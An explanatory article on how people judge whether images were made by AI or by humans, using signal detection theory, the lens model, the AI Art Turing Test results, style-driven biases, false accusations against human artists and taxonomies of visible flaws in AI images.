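# How people judge whether an image was made by AI or by a person, and why they get it wrong

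## What judging the maker of an image involves

When a picture has no label, viewers have to judge for themselves whether a person or an AI system made it. This judgment, called source attribution, depends on what they notice in the picture and what they believe about painters, cameras and machines. The same observation can lead to opposite answers. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) collected reactions from Polish master's students of cognitive and computer science to a portrait of a shiba inu in a spacesuit, done in the style of a sixteenth-century oil painting. One viewer found the mixture of dog and astronaut chaotic and concluded that a machine made the picture, while another found the mixture creative and concluded that a person did. The picture came from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, so the viewer who saw creativity was wrong. The viewer who saw chaos was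 right, but this one case doesn't show that chaos is a good sign of AI.

### From prompt to picture

Many text-to-image systems use diffusion models, according to Shirvani's *Image Generation Models* (2026). In training, developers add random noise to real images until only noise remains, and the model learns to predict the noise that was added. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the system produces a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time over dozens of steps, each guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt (the user's description of the picture). Autoregressive models, another type of system, build the image one piece after another. A diffusion model's starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time the noise changes, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

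A person usually writes the prompt for an AI image, looks at the result, rewrites the prompt and picks an output to keep. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) started with simple scene descriptions, then added details of clothing, setting, camera and film. They made more than 3,000 images this way and kept 450 that did not look AI-generated to them at first glance. The US Copyright Office, as quoted in the National Law Review, compares revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

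Tests of source attribution count a picture made by prompting an AI model as AI-generated, however many attempts went into it. U.S. copyright law makes a similar distinction. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts is not enough to make somebody the author of the output, although creative arrangement or modification of the output can be protected. The distinction matters here because somebody has nearly always selected the AI pictures that people see in a test or a magazine.

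### Two errors and two kinds of test

A judge can mistake AI work for human work or human work for AI work. For photographs, "human" means that somebody took the picture with a camera. People made the first error when they believed the AI-generated images of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket that went viral in March 2023. Kamali and colleagues also mention a politician who publicly and wrongly claimed that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated. Advice that makes people more suspicious may protect them from AI-generated images but also lead them to reject more real photographs.

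Researchers measure source attribution in two main ways. In a paired test, participants see one AI-generated and one human-made image together and say which is which. Gajewska, for example, showed the astronaut dog beside a painting of a cat by the artist Léa Roche and asked which one AI had created. Anyone who picked the cat also mistook the dog for human work, because a wrong answer in a paired test always involves both errors. In a single-image test, participants see one image at a time and say whether AI or a person made it, so they can make either error without the other, and can even answer "human" every time.

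The paired format may well be easier. Gajewska suggests that a viewer with two pictures can look for the less ideal one, and her participants tended to justify their choice by saying that one picture was "too" something, or "less" something than the other. She compared the two formats, but she used five pairs for one test and three different pictures for the other, so any difference in scores could come from the pictures rather than the format.

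Any score depends heavily on the choice of pictures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed people 20 portraits, one at a time, and found a mean accuracy of 85%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also used 20 single images per session and found 54%, barely above guessing. The two experiments used different generators and participants, but they also selected images differently, as Pavão deliberately chose AI images that would be difficult to judge. Accuracy can vary just as widely within one experiment. In the study by Kamali and colleagues, the share of correct answers ranged from 32% for the most convincing AI image to 99% for the least convincing, and from 28% to 92% for real photographs. An experimenter who used only images from one end of that range could find that people are usually wrong or almost always right.

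Experimenters pick the generator and the prompts, discard failed outputs, and choose the human works for comparison. Gajewska took images that OpenAI had posted on social media, presumably among its better ones, and then looked for human paintings similar in style and content. The AI Art Turing Test, an online test that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2024 with about 11,000 participants and 50 pictures, used AI images submitted by people who make AI art, according to *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Kamali and colleagues excluded from their main analyses every image that more than 90% of answers got right, because they wanted to study ambiguous cases. They also ran a second phase with 482 images, in which they kept everything the generators returned for 39 prompts, and concluded that human curation significantly affects how well people do. Selecting images is legitimate,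 but it changes the question a study answers, because a curated set resembles what a careful forger would circulate, while an uncurated set resembles what the software produces when nobody is checking.

### Cues, and how they fail

An image doesn't show who made it, so viewers have to infer the maker from cues. A cue here is any feature of the image, or of the viewer's response to it, that the viewer treats as evidence of who made it. A sixth finger is a cue in the image. Being moved by a painting can serve as evidence in the same way, though Chen and colleagues treat it separately because it is a response in the viewer.

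The standard framework for such inferences is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with weather forecasting. A forecaster cannot observe tomorrow's weather, so they infer it from cues such as today's temperature and rainfall, as if viewing it through a lens. One side of the lens represents how each cue relates to the truth, and the other represents how each cue relates to the judgment. Accuracy is the match between judgment and truth, and explaining it requires studying both sides.

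For images, the side facing the truth gives cue validity, which is how well a cue separates AI-generated from human-made images. The side facing the judge gives cue use, which is how strongly, and in which direction, the cue moves people's answers, whether or not they mention it. Cue validity depends on the set of images. Malformed hands may separate the two kinds well in one collection but hardly at all in another where somebody has removed the images with malformed hands, and Kim and Kim warn that cues which gave away older generators may not work for newer ones. Cues also overlap, and one effect can have several causes. For example, a smudged hand may come from a generator or from a painter who was bad at hands.

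People judging an image can ignore a valid cue, rely on an invalid one, or use a valid one in the wrong direction. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found examples close to all three of these errors in one set of 100 AI-generated and 100 real White faces. They had 124 people judge which faces were real. Another 610 people, who did not know that any face was AI-generated, each rated the faces on one of 14 attributes. The researchers could then check whether an attribute differed between AI-generated and real faces, and whether faces that scored high on it were more often judged real.

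AI faces were more average than real ones, meaning closer to the typical face, but averageness had no reliable effect on people's answers, so a valid cue went unused. Smooth skin pushed people strongly towards answering "AI" (a standardized coefficient of −0.61) but did not reliably help distinguish AI faces from real ones, making it the closest example of an invalid cue that people use. Facial proportions misled people most, because they took well-proportioned faces for human and the AI faces were better proportioned.

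People may also use the right cues and interpret them correctly, but still misjudge images because those cues are weak. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found this in lie detection, where people rarely relied on the wrong signs, but liars and truth-tellers did not behave very differently. Whether the same is true of images matters for training, because teaching people better cues helps only if better cues exist.

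The lie-detection research also suggests that the cues people cite can differ from the cues that influence their answers. People say they watch for averted eyes, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their verdicts (r = −0.15), while an impression of incompetence correlated much more strongly (r = 0.59). The same caution applies to people's explanations of how they judge images. Gajewska asked participants to justify their choices in writing, and Kim and Kim had theirs report their strategies after the last portrait. Both methods record what people believe about their own reasoning, or what they can put into words. Kamali and colleagues point to earlier deepfake research in which viewers noticed visual flaws but seldom connected them with manipulation.

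Ratings by separate observers, as in the study of faces, avoid this problem because nobody has to explain anything, but they don't establish which feature caused an answer. If people tend to answer "AI" for smooth-skinned faces, the cause may be something that goes along with smooth skin, such as heavy retouching or studio light. To isolate one cause, a researcher has to change one feature and keep the rest of the picture the same. Kamali and colleagues tried something similar when they generated the same pose as a 3D render, a studio photoshoot and a phone snapshot.

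### Sensitivity and response bias

Percent correct, the usual score, depends on both how well a judge distinguishes the two kinds of image and how far the judge leans towards one answer regardless of the image. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The theory assumes that every image gives the judge an impression of human work, stronger for some images than for others. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Across many images, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for human-made images and one for AI images. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance from the criterion to the point where the curves cross, at which neither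 answer is favoured.

Both follow from two shares. Let H be the share of human-made images that the judge calls human, and F the share of AI images that the judge calls human. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot separate the two kinds at all. A negative c means a leaning towards "human", and a positive c a leaning towards "AI". Some researchers treat "AI" as the answer to be detected, as *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) does, and then the sign of c has the opposite meaning.

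Two hypothetical judges each see 50 human-made and 50 AI-generated pictures, one at a time. Judge A says that 40 of the human-made pictures and 30 of the AI-generated ones were made by people. Judge B is less willing to say this, and does so for only 20 of the human-made pictures and 10 of the AI-generated ones. Judge A's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. Judge B's is −0.25 − (−0.84), which is also about 0.59.

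| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| H (human-made images called human) | 80% | 40% |
| F (AI images called human) | 60% | 20% |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| AI work taken for human work | 30 | 10 |
| Human work taken for AI output | 10 | 30 |

The two judges are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but they make opposite errors. Their equal accuracy also depends on the even split between human-made and AI-generated pictures. If 10 pictures were human-made and 90 were AI-generated, with H and F unchanged, A would get 44 right and B would get 76, although neither would have become better or worse at telling the two kinds apart.

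Real judges do not always lean toward one answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports, from the public data of Kim and Kim's experiment, that participants recognized 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of AI portraits. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of almost zero. A d′ can also be negative. Miller and colleagues' participants had a d′ of −0.49 because they saw a difference between the AI faces and the real ones but attached the labels the wrong way round.

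Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is free of response bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot check with a single-image test that has two possible answers. If a judge gets every human-made picture right, H is 100% and its z is infinite, so researchers move such values slightly inward before calculating. This correction can matter when each person judges only a few pictures.

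A paired test needs no criterion, because the viewer only decides which of two impressions is stronger. It therefore measures sensitivity but not a general leaning towards "human" or "AI". If the assumptions about the curves hold, the expected share of correct answers in a paired test is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the normal curve back into a share. This gives about 66% for both A and B. A judge with the same d′ and no bias would score about 62% on single images, so part of the gap between 60% and 66% comes from bias and the rest from having two pictures to compare.

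## How often judges are wrong, and how style decides the direction

People recognize AI-generated images less often as the generators improve. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early models of Midjourney, a text-to-image service, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure falls to 54%, which Das describes as close to chance.

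Whether 54% is close to chance depends on what it measures. If it is the share of all answers that were right, and people judged an even mix of real and AI images, chance is 50%, because a guesser is right half the time whichever answer they favour. But Das describes how often people identified the AI-generated images, which suggests that 54% is a hit rate, the share of AI images that people called AI. A hit rate has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how often a guesser answers "AI". Someone who gives that answer for 80% of pictures without looking at them has a hit rate of 80%. A hit rate of 54% therefore amounts to guessing only if people also call about 54% of real images AI. If they called only 30% of real images AI, their d′ would be about 0.62, which is weak but clearly above zero.

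The fall from 71% to 54% is easier to interpret than either number alone. If the same people judged the older and newer AI images under the same conditions, their accuracy on real images contributes equally to both values of d′ and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Sensitivity then fell by z(0.71) − z(0.54), or 0.55 − 0.10, which is about 0.45. That is a large loss, since total sensitivity in this field is often only about 0.5.

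Getting half of the AI images right doesn't have to mean that people are guessing. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) asked 33 high school students in visual arts courses to judge six human-made and six AI-generated artworks. They were right 59.8% of the time overall but exactly 50% of the time on the AI works, which Razak equates with random guessing. Since there were equal numbers of each kind, the students must have recognized about 70% of the human works. If they had simply guessed "human" 70% of the time, they would have done as well on the human works but got only 30% of the AI works right. Their rates give a d′ of about 0.51 and a c of about −0.26, so they had some ability to tell the two kinds apart and also leaned towards "human". With so few students and artworks, neither estimate is precise.

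Studies with more participants find similar overall accuracy. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. Pavão's 54%, from 165 participants, is a share of all answers, so it means something different from Epoch AI's 54%. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) cites a survey in which Americans did about as well as chance, though it came from an identity verification company, which has a commercial interest in the problem. These totals don't show which kind of picture people got wrong. The best record of that is the AI Art Turing Test, because Scott Alexander published the individual answers.

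### The design of the AI Art Turing Test

According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander first planned a set of 40 pictures, with five human and five AI works in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. Readers who make AI art then sent him so many good submissions that he extended the set to 50. The final version had 24 human and 26 AI works, in nearly equal numbers within each style.

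The human pictures ranged from a fifteenth-century Italian panel painting to works by Jean-Michel Basquiat, David Hockney and contemporary digital illustrators. Alexander credits nine of the 26 AI pictures to one reader, Ryan Wise, and eight to another, Jack Galler. Most of the others came from hobbyists who post their images online. The test's sample of AI art therefore depended heavily on two people's taste and skill in prompting.

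Alexander removed AI and human pictures that would have been easy to identify. He rejected AI submissions with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar deformities, and avoided most pictures in what he calls DALL-E's "house style" because he thought everyone already recognized it. He also avoided styles that do more with colour and lighting than most human artists would have the patience for. Among human works, he avoided legible text and complicated poses, such as those of wrestlers, because AI generators mostly failed at both. He left out pop art because he thought its clean lines and repeated images didn't suit AI.

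He concluded that the test shows how well people identify AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, and that real life usually offers other clues. The test is therefore well suited to studying what people rely on when a picture has no obvious defect, and they relied in large part on style.

Respondents were readers of Alexander's blog who chose to take part, so they probably knew more about AI than the general public. A programmer who rebuilt the test as a website pointed out in *AI Art Turing Test* (2024) that Alexander ignored unanswered pictures when he calculated the scores, so people could raise their score by skipping the ones they were unsure about. This had little effect on the mean score. Chen and colleagues counted 542,208 judgments by 11,123 people, out of a possible 556,150 for 50 questions each, so only about 2.5% of answers are missing. Some are missing because an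 error in the form hid one portrait from part of the audience. Even if every missing answer counted as wrong, the mean would fall by only one or two points.

### A weak ability and almost no overall leaning

The median score was 60% and the mean 60.6%. Respondents found the test harder than they had expected, with a median difficulty rating of 4 out of 5. Chen and colleagues calculated that they called the human pictures human 63% of the time and the AI pictures human 42% of the time. With H = 0.63 and F = 0.42,

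d′ = 0.33 − (−0.20) ≈ 0.53

c = −[0.33 + (−0.20)] / 2 ≈ −0.07

A d′ of 0.53 means the respondents were only weakly able to tell AI images from human ones. The c is very close to zero, which means that as a group they hardly favoured either answer. They answered "human" about 52% of the time, and 48% of the pictures were human.

Alexander also compared the result with a standard he attributes to Alan Turing, under which a machine passes if 30% of people take it for a human. The AI pictures passed, since about 40% of people mistook the average one for human work. But respondents also mistook human pictures for AI output 37% of the time. The standard ignores this second error, so it can't show whether people see a difference, because even the crudest generator would pass if people answered "human" to everything.

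The averages also hide large differences between individual pictures. Chen and colleagues report that 9% of respondents judged *Ancient Gate* human and 83% judged *Paris Scene* human, though both are AI-generated. Each figure excludes the people who chose that picture as their favourite. The gap of 74 percentage points between these two AI pictures is more than three times the average gap of 21 points between human and AI pictures. Something about how a picture looked affected people's answers far more than who had made it.

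### Opposite leanings in different styles

Alexander told respondents beforehand that both human and AI art came in a variety of styles, and that they shouldn't call a picture human just because it looked like an oil painting or AI just because it looked digital. They did so anyway. Astral Codex Ten reports that if exactly half the pictures in each style had been human, people would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century art human and 31% of the digital art.

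So the overall c of almost zero is an average of strong leanings in opposite directions. A worked example shows how strong they might be. Suppose that respondents had the same sensitivity, 0.53, within each of these two styles. The shares of 75% and 31% then determine the rest:

| | Nineteenth-century art | Digital art |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "human" answers in an even mix | 75% | 31% |
| Implied c | −0.70 | +0.51 |
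| Human works that people call human | 83% | 40% |
| AI works that people call human | 67% | 22% |
| Correct answers | 58% | 59% |

Under this assumption, people would accept two thirds of the AI imitations of nineteenth-century painting as human work and reject 60% of the digital pictures that human artists made. Accuracy is nearly the same in both columns, just as the hypothetical judges A and B were equally accurate despite leaning in opposite directions.

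The example also suggests that these leanings lower the total score only slightly. Judges with a d′ of 0.53 and no leaning would be right about 60.5% of the time, only one or two points more than in the table. Alexander names the clumping of answers by style as one reason for the poor performance, but it is probably a minor one. People did badly mainly because they could hardly tell the pictures apart. Their leaning by style changed which pictures they misjudged, making them more likely to accept AI pictures that looked like old paintings as human work and to mistake human artists' digital work for AI.

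Within a narrower style, however, the leaning could accompany answers that were worse than guessing. Alexander found that respondents identified every Impressionist painting in the test as human except the only one a person had painted, Paul Gauguin's *Entrance to the Village of Osny* (1882). The AI-generated Impressionist pictures were also among the best liked in the test and the Gauguin was not, which may have contributed to the result. Since the test included only one real Impressionist painting, the result could be due more to that particular painting than to Impressionism. It does show that people can generally associate a style with human artists and still fail to recognize a human painting in that style.

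Respondents made the opposite mistake with digital art, taking human work for AI. The human work they most often misjudged was Mitchell Stuart's *Victorian Megaship*, which the test listed as "Giant Ship". Large majorities also voted that several other digital pictures by human artists were AI-generated. Both AI systems and digital illustrators can produce a picture of an enormous ship, and Alexander had already removed the AI pictures whose defects might have made them easy to tell apart from human work.

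Style did not decide every answer. Jean-Auguste-Dominique Ingres painted *The Apotheosis of Homer* in 1827, yet 60% of respondents thought it was AI-generated, perhaps because its Greek lettering looks like gibberish to an English reader. LJ Koh's digital painting of an angelic woman from the Warhammer fantasy universe divided people most. Some of those who answered correctly had recognized the symbols on the uniforms as accurate, and Alexander wrote that he would have disqualified the picture if he had noticed this. Each style also had only about a dozen pictures. Thousands of people judged each picture, so the percentage for each one is precise, but a different dozen nineteenth-century pictures could have produced a figure some way from 75%.

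### Earlier leanings towards "human"

Researchers had linked style to attribution before the AI Art Turing Test, but they compared different styles. In *The Role of AI Attribution Knowledge in the Evaluation of Artwork* (2022), Harsha Gangadharbatla surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that they could not accurately identify AI-generated art. The workers tended to attribute representational art, which depicts recognizable things, to humans and abstract art to machines. Chen and colleagues mention the same association.

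Another early result partly agrees with this. In *Eyes can tell*, Zhou and Kawabata (2023) summarize earlier work in which participants leaned towards "human" overall. They called representational images human much more than 50% of the time and abstract images human about 50% of the time, so abstraction did not push them towards "AI".

These findings do not fit easily with the 2024 results for digital art. *Victorian Megaship* was the human work that most people got wrong, even though it depicts a recognizable subject, a ship. Other human works in the digital group depict a sports car and an anime character. One plausible reason for the difference is that people's idea of what AI art looks like depends on the AI art they have seen. Early experiments with generated art often produced blurred or half-recognizable forms, while later text-to-image systems produced the polished illustrations that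 are now common online. The studies used different pictures and different kinds of participants, though, so the difference could have other causes.

Before the main experiments in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) ran a pilot test with 28 unlabelled images in a range of artistic styles. Participants indicated that most of the images looked human-made. In their second experiment, the researchers therefore assumed that a group shown no labels believed the images were made by people. The pilot recorded participants' impressions but gives no rate of correct answers, so it shows that they leaned towards "human" but provides little evidence of how well they could tell AI images from human ones. In the first experiment, more than 70% of participants said that they could not have told the two kinds apart without labels.

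Zhou and Kawabata measured accuracy directly, using 20 landscape paintings from a research collection and 20 landscapes they generated with Disco Diffusion, an early open-source diffusion system. Their prompts combined titles or descriptions of paintings with painters' names, such as "Café Terrace at Night" with Vincent van Gogh. The researchers erased the artists' signatures, and the two sets did not differ significantly in average hue, saturation, brightness or disorder of the pixels. Thirty-four Japanese undergraduates without training in art criticism looked at each picture for 20 seconds while a device tracked their eyes, then rated all the pictures. Nobody told them that any of the pictures came from an AI system until after the ratings, when they had to say which ones a human had made.

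The students recognized 68% of the human paintings but only 43% of the AI ones. Recognition of famous works can explain only a little of the difference. One human painting scored 67.5 out of 100 for familiarity and no other picture scored much above 30, and a single painting out of 20 can raise the success rate by five percentage points at most. The larger part of the difference is a leaning towards "human", as a comparison with the two later tests of artworks shows:

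| | Human works called human | AI works called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Kawabata, 34 undergraduates | 68% | 57% | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| AI Art Turing Test, 11,123 blog readers | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Razak, 33 art students | 70% | 50% | 0.51 | −0.26 |

The difference between the first two rows may come from the styles of the images rather than from people growing more suspicious between 2023 and 2024. Zhou and Kawabata showed only landscapes in the manner of well-known painters, while the AI Art Turing Test included a large group of digital pictures. If people tend to answer "human" for painted styles and "AI" for digital ones, c should be negative in the first test and near zero in the second, even if nobody's attitude changed. Razak's students leaned the same way as Zhou and Kawabata's participants, although their test is the most recent of the three. We can therefore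 learn little about people in general from an overall leaning unless we know which styles the test used.

### Whether style is a reasonable guide

The respondents in Alexander's test may have had good reason to judge by style. If most AI images online look digital, and few people use AI to imitate nineteenth-century landscapes, then a digital look is real evidence that an image is AI-made, and it would be a mistake to ignore it just because Alexander said to. The premise is plausible. Alexander's remark about a familiar DALL-E house style supports it, although that remark is an impression not based on a count.

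Suppose that a viewer's feed contains 1,000 pictures in the following proportions, which are invented for the sake of the argument:

| | Looks digital | Looks painted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Human-made | 240 | 360 | 600 |

Someone who calls every digital-looking picture AI and every painted-looking picture human gets 720 of the 1,000 right. That is much better than the 60% that Alexander's respondents achieved, and it requires only recognizing a picture's style. The same rule is right only 50% of the time on a test where people made half of the pictures in each style.

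Signal detection theory gives the exact relation between the mix and the best threshold. At a point x standard deviations above the place where the two curves cross, the impression is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a human picture as from an AI picture. The judge should answer "human" when this number is greater than the odds of AI to human before looking. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is therefore

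c = ln(share of AI pictures ÷ share of human pictures) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. In an even mix the logarithm is zero, and so is the best c. Because d′ stands below the line, a judge who can see little in the pictures should rely heavily on the mix. With a d′ of 0.53, the digital pictures in the invented feed call for a c of about +0.76. For the painted ones the best c is about −4.1, which in practice means answering "human" every time.

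The same formula can be used in reverse to find the belief that would justify a person's leaning. In the worked example for the AI Art Turing Test, c was −0.70 for nineteenth-century art and +0.51 for digital art. These thresholds would be ideal for somebody who expected 59% of the nineteenth-century pictures to be human and 57% of the digital ones to be AI. Because both expectations are modest, the respondents could have been reasoning fairly sensibly from a slightly wrong idea of the mix, without believing that AI cannot imitate an oil painting.

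The defence still holds only if the pictures a viewer is judging match the ones the viewer learned from. In the AI Art Turing Test they did not match, because Alexander had balanced the styles. Outside a test, a general feed, an art competition and a forum for illustrators contain different mixtures of pictures, so a rule that works in one may fail in another. The mixture also changes over time, as the shift from suspicion of abstract art to suspicion of digital art may illustrate. And a generator is not tied to one style. Zhou and Kawabata obtained their landscapes by adding a painter's name to the prompt, and anybody who wants an AI picture to pass as human work can likewise choose a style that people trust.

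Even when the match is good, the errors fall unevenly. In the invented feed, the rule is right 72% of the time, but it wrongly labels 240 human pictures as AI. Those 240 are all the digital pictures made by people, and the rule never mislabels a person's work in a traditional style. The formula gives equal weight to calling a human picture AI and calling an AI picture human. When calling a picture AI has consequences for the person who made it, a fair judge should demand more evidence than the formula requires, and a style shared by thousands of artists is weak evidence that any one of them used AI.

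### Accusations against human artists

Artists have also faced such accusations outside tests. In December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, a large art forum on Reddit, banned the digital artist Ben Moran for posting *A Muse in Warzone*, a fantasy painting for a book cover, because they took it for AI output, which the forum did not allow. Moran denied using AI and offered to send the moderators the working file. One replied that the design was so obviously AI-like that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and advised Moran, if serious about art, to find a different style. BuzzFeed News reported that Moran had spent about 100 hours on the picture.

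In that answer, the moderator treated the style itself as the offence, so no evidence about who made the painting could help. Someone who merely infers the maker from the style can still change their mind when the artist produces a file with all the layers. Unless AI submissions had already become very common on the forum, the moderator should also have been slower than an ordinary viewer to conclude that a digital picture was AI-generated, because a forum where illustrators post their own work and the rules forbid AI images should contain a larger share of human digital art than the internet at large.

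Human artists may lose some credit for their skill just because viewers know an image might be AI-made, even if nobody accuses them of using AI. In their second experiment, Horton and colleagues told one group that some of the images were human-made and others AI-made, without saying which. This group rated the images as less skilful than a group that saw the same images and heard nothing about AI.

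In 2025 PlayStation's YouTube channel showed the trailer for *Little Droid*, a game by the small studio Stamina Zero. Commenters dismissed the cover art as AI-generated. The studio denied it and, according to the BBC, published a video with early sketches and layered Photoshop files to show how the picture was made. Moran had offered the moderators of r/Art the same kind of evidence.

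## Visible mistakes in anatomy, lettering and physics

A viewer who cannot ask for layered files can still look for mistakes in the picture. A hand with six fingers seems to be much better evidence of AI than a digital style, because thousands of artists work digitally and hardly any of them paint hands with six fingers.

A visible mistake is a detail that doesn't match how bodies, writing, objects or light work. Examples are an arm with two elbows, a shop sign in letters that belong to no alphabet, a chair leg that stops short of the floor, a fork that passes through somebody's hand and a shadow that falls towards the lamp. An unusual subject isn't a mistake. Gajewska's picture of an astronaut dog contains no mistake if the dog has a normal dog's anatomy.

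Viewers tend not to distinguish visible mistakes from content that merely looks unusual or too perfect. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark traces of AI generation in 52 AI images and explain their choices. Some pointed to wrong anatomy, impossible physics or illegible writing. Others pointed to atypical content or a lack of imperfections, neither of which contradicts how the world works.

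### Five categories of flaw

Kamali and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of flaws in AI-generated images of people. They began with the research literature, media guides and online forums, then revised the list as they generated their own images and read participants' comments. Not all of the taxonomy's five categories consist of mistakes.

Anatomical implausibilities are errors in bodies, such as missing fingers, teeth that overlap the lips, or limbs that merge with another person's. In one of the researchers' examples, a woman in a group picture has an abnormally long neck.

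Functional implausibilities are objects that could not work, or that people hold or wear in ways that make no sense. In one image a guitar's strings hang slack, and in another a backpack strap merges into a denim jacket. The researchers also include garbled lettering, such as incomprehensible text on a shirt.

Physics errors involve light, reflection and perspective. In one picture, shadows fall in inconsistent directions, and in another, a woman's reflection in a mirror does not match the direction her face is turned.

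Stylistic artifacts include waxy skin, glossy hair and a cinematic look. Most of these make a picture look too polished, which is a separate cue from visible mistakes. But the category also includes parts of one image that differ in sharpness, as if they came from different scenes, and this is a mistake in a supposed photograph.

Sociocultural implausibilities are scenes that clash with social norms, a particular culture or history, such as bathing suits at a funeral. Most are unusual subjects rather than visible mistakes. An image of Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts and hats that their uniform doesn't usually include is closer to a mistake, but only a viewer who knows the uniform could notice it.

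### Detection in pictures of people

The main phase of the experiment ran from February to June 2024 on a public website, where 37,568 visitors gave 539,749 answers. They saw one image at a time from the 450 AI images and 149 real photographs, and learned the right answer after each one. They recognized 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.35 and almost no response bias. That is more than twice the sensitivity in the AI Art Turing Test, even though the researchers had left out the images that nearly everybody got right. The feedback may have helped. Photographs also give viewers more to check, because paintings can depart from the laws of optics in ways that photographs can't.

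Kamali and colleagues expected complicated scenes to be easier to judge, since each additional person or object gives the generator another chance to go wrong. They conclude that accuracy did increase with complexity, but their averages support this only in part:

| Scene, from simplest to most complex | AI images recognized | Real photographs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
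| Full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Candid groups were the most complex scenes, yet people recognized AI-generated ones hardly more often than AI portraits. Excluding easy images may have hidden part of the effect of complexity. The researchers found it hard to generate anything other than portraits without noticeable flaws, so they probably excluded a disproportionate number of full-body and group scenes. The difference is clearer among the most convincing tenth of images, which included 16% of the AI portraits but only 3% of the AI posed groups. Portraits usually have a blurred background and a simple pose, and retouching makes many real ones look artificial too.

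People judged images more accurately when they had longer to look. After the first five images, the website randomly limited how long each picture stayed on the screen. With one second, people correctly identified 72% of both AI images and real photographs, and with five seconds they identified 77% of both. Accuracy on AI images kept rising, to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty, while accuracy on real photographs levelled off. This is probably because a longer search can reveal a flaw in an AI image, such as a malformed hand, while a real photograph usually has no such flaw to find and no single detail that proves a camera took it.

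Some flaws take longer to notice than others. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% on images with functional flaws, compared with 11% on images with anatomical or stylistic ones. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, and noticing them requires some knowledge of the object. Participants recognized an image of a player with an asymmetrical tennis racket and slack strings as AI-generated only 54% of the time, compared with 84% for an image of three students with malformed fingers.

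The researchers also recorded which flaws appeared in the 218 images that people recognized less than 80% of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same whether an image contained an anatomical flaw (65.0%), a stylistic one (64.9%) or a functional one (64.1%). More flaws did not necessarily make an image easier to recognize. One picture of a woman had a flawed hand, an implausible table, odd wall panels and an over-soft face, but only 38% of answers identified it as AI-generated. Recognition evidently depends on whether viewers notice the flaws, and researchers who study every corner of an image count more of them than an ordinary viewer notices.

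Participants could also explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and 34,675 comments resulted. The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to sort them:

| Type of flaw | Comments that mention it | Difficult images that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 61% | 51% |
| Stylistic | 30% | 39% |
| Functional | 21% | 59% |
| Physics | 15% | 9% |
| Sociocultural | 4% | 6% |

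People mentioned bodies far more often than objects, although functional flaws were the most common type in the difficult images. This suggests that viewers inspect hands and faces at the expense of everything else, but does not prove it, because the two columns cover different images. The comments come from the whole experiment, while the researchers searched for flaws only in images that many people had misjudged. Functional flaws may be common in those images because people overlook them. Poletti and colleagues found a similar preference when people clicked on the images. Where they marked a person, they concentrated on the face and hands.

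### Detection in rooms, buildings and landscapes

If people rely so heavily on anatomy, pictures without people should take away their main evidence. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) tested such pictures in April 2025. They showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 real photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, architecture and interiors, one at a time and without a time limit. The AI images came from five openly available generators, with five images from each. None of the images contained text, because the generators could not produce it well enough.

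Participants were right 63.7% of the time. They recognized about 68% of the AI images and 59% of the photographs, so d′ was about 0.70, roughly half the value for Kamali and colleagues' pictures of people. The lack of bodies in the images may explain some of the difference, but the generators were also newer and the participants received no feedback.

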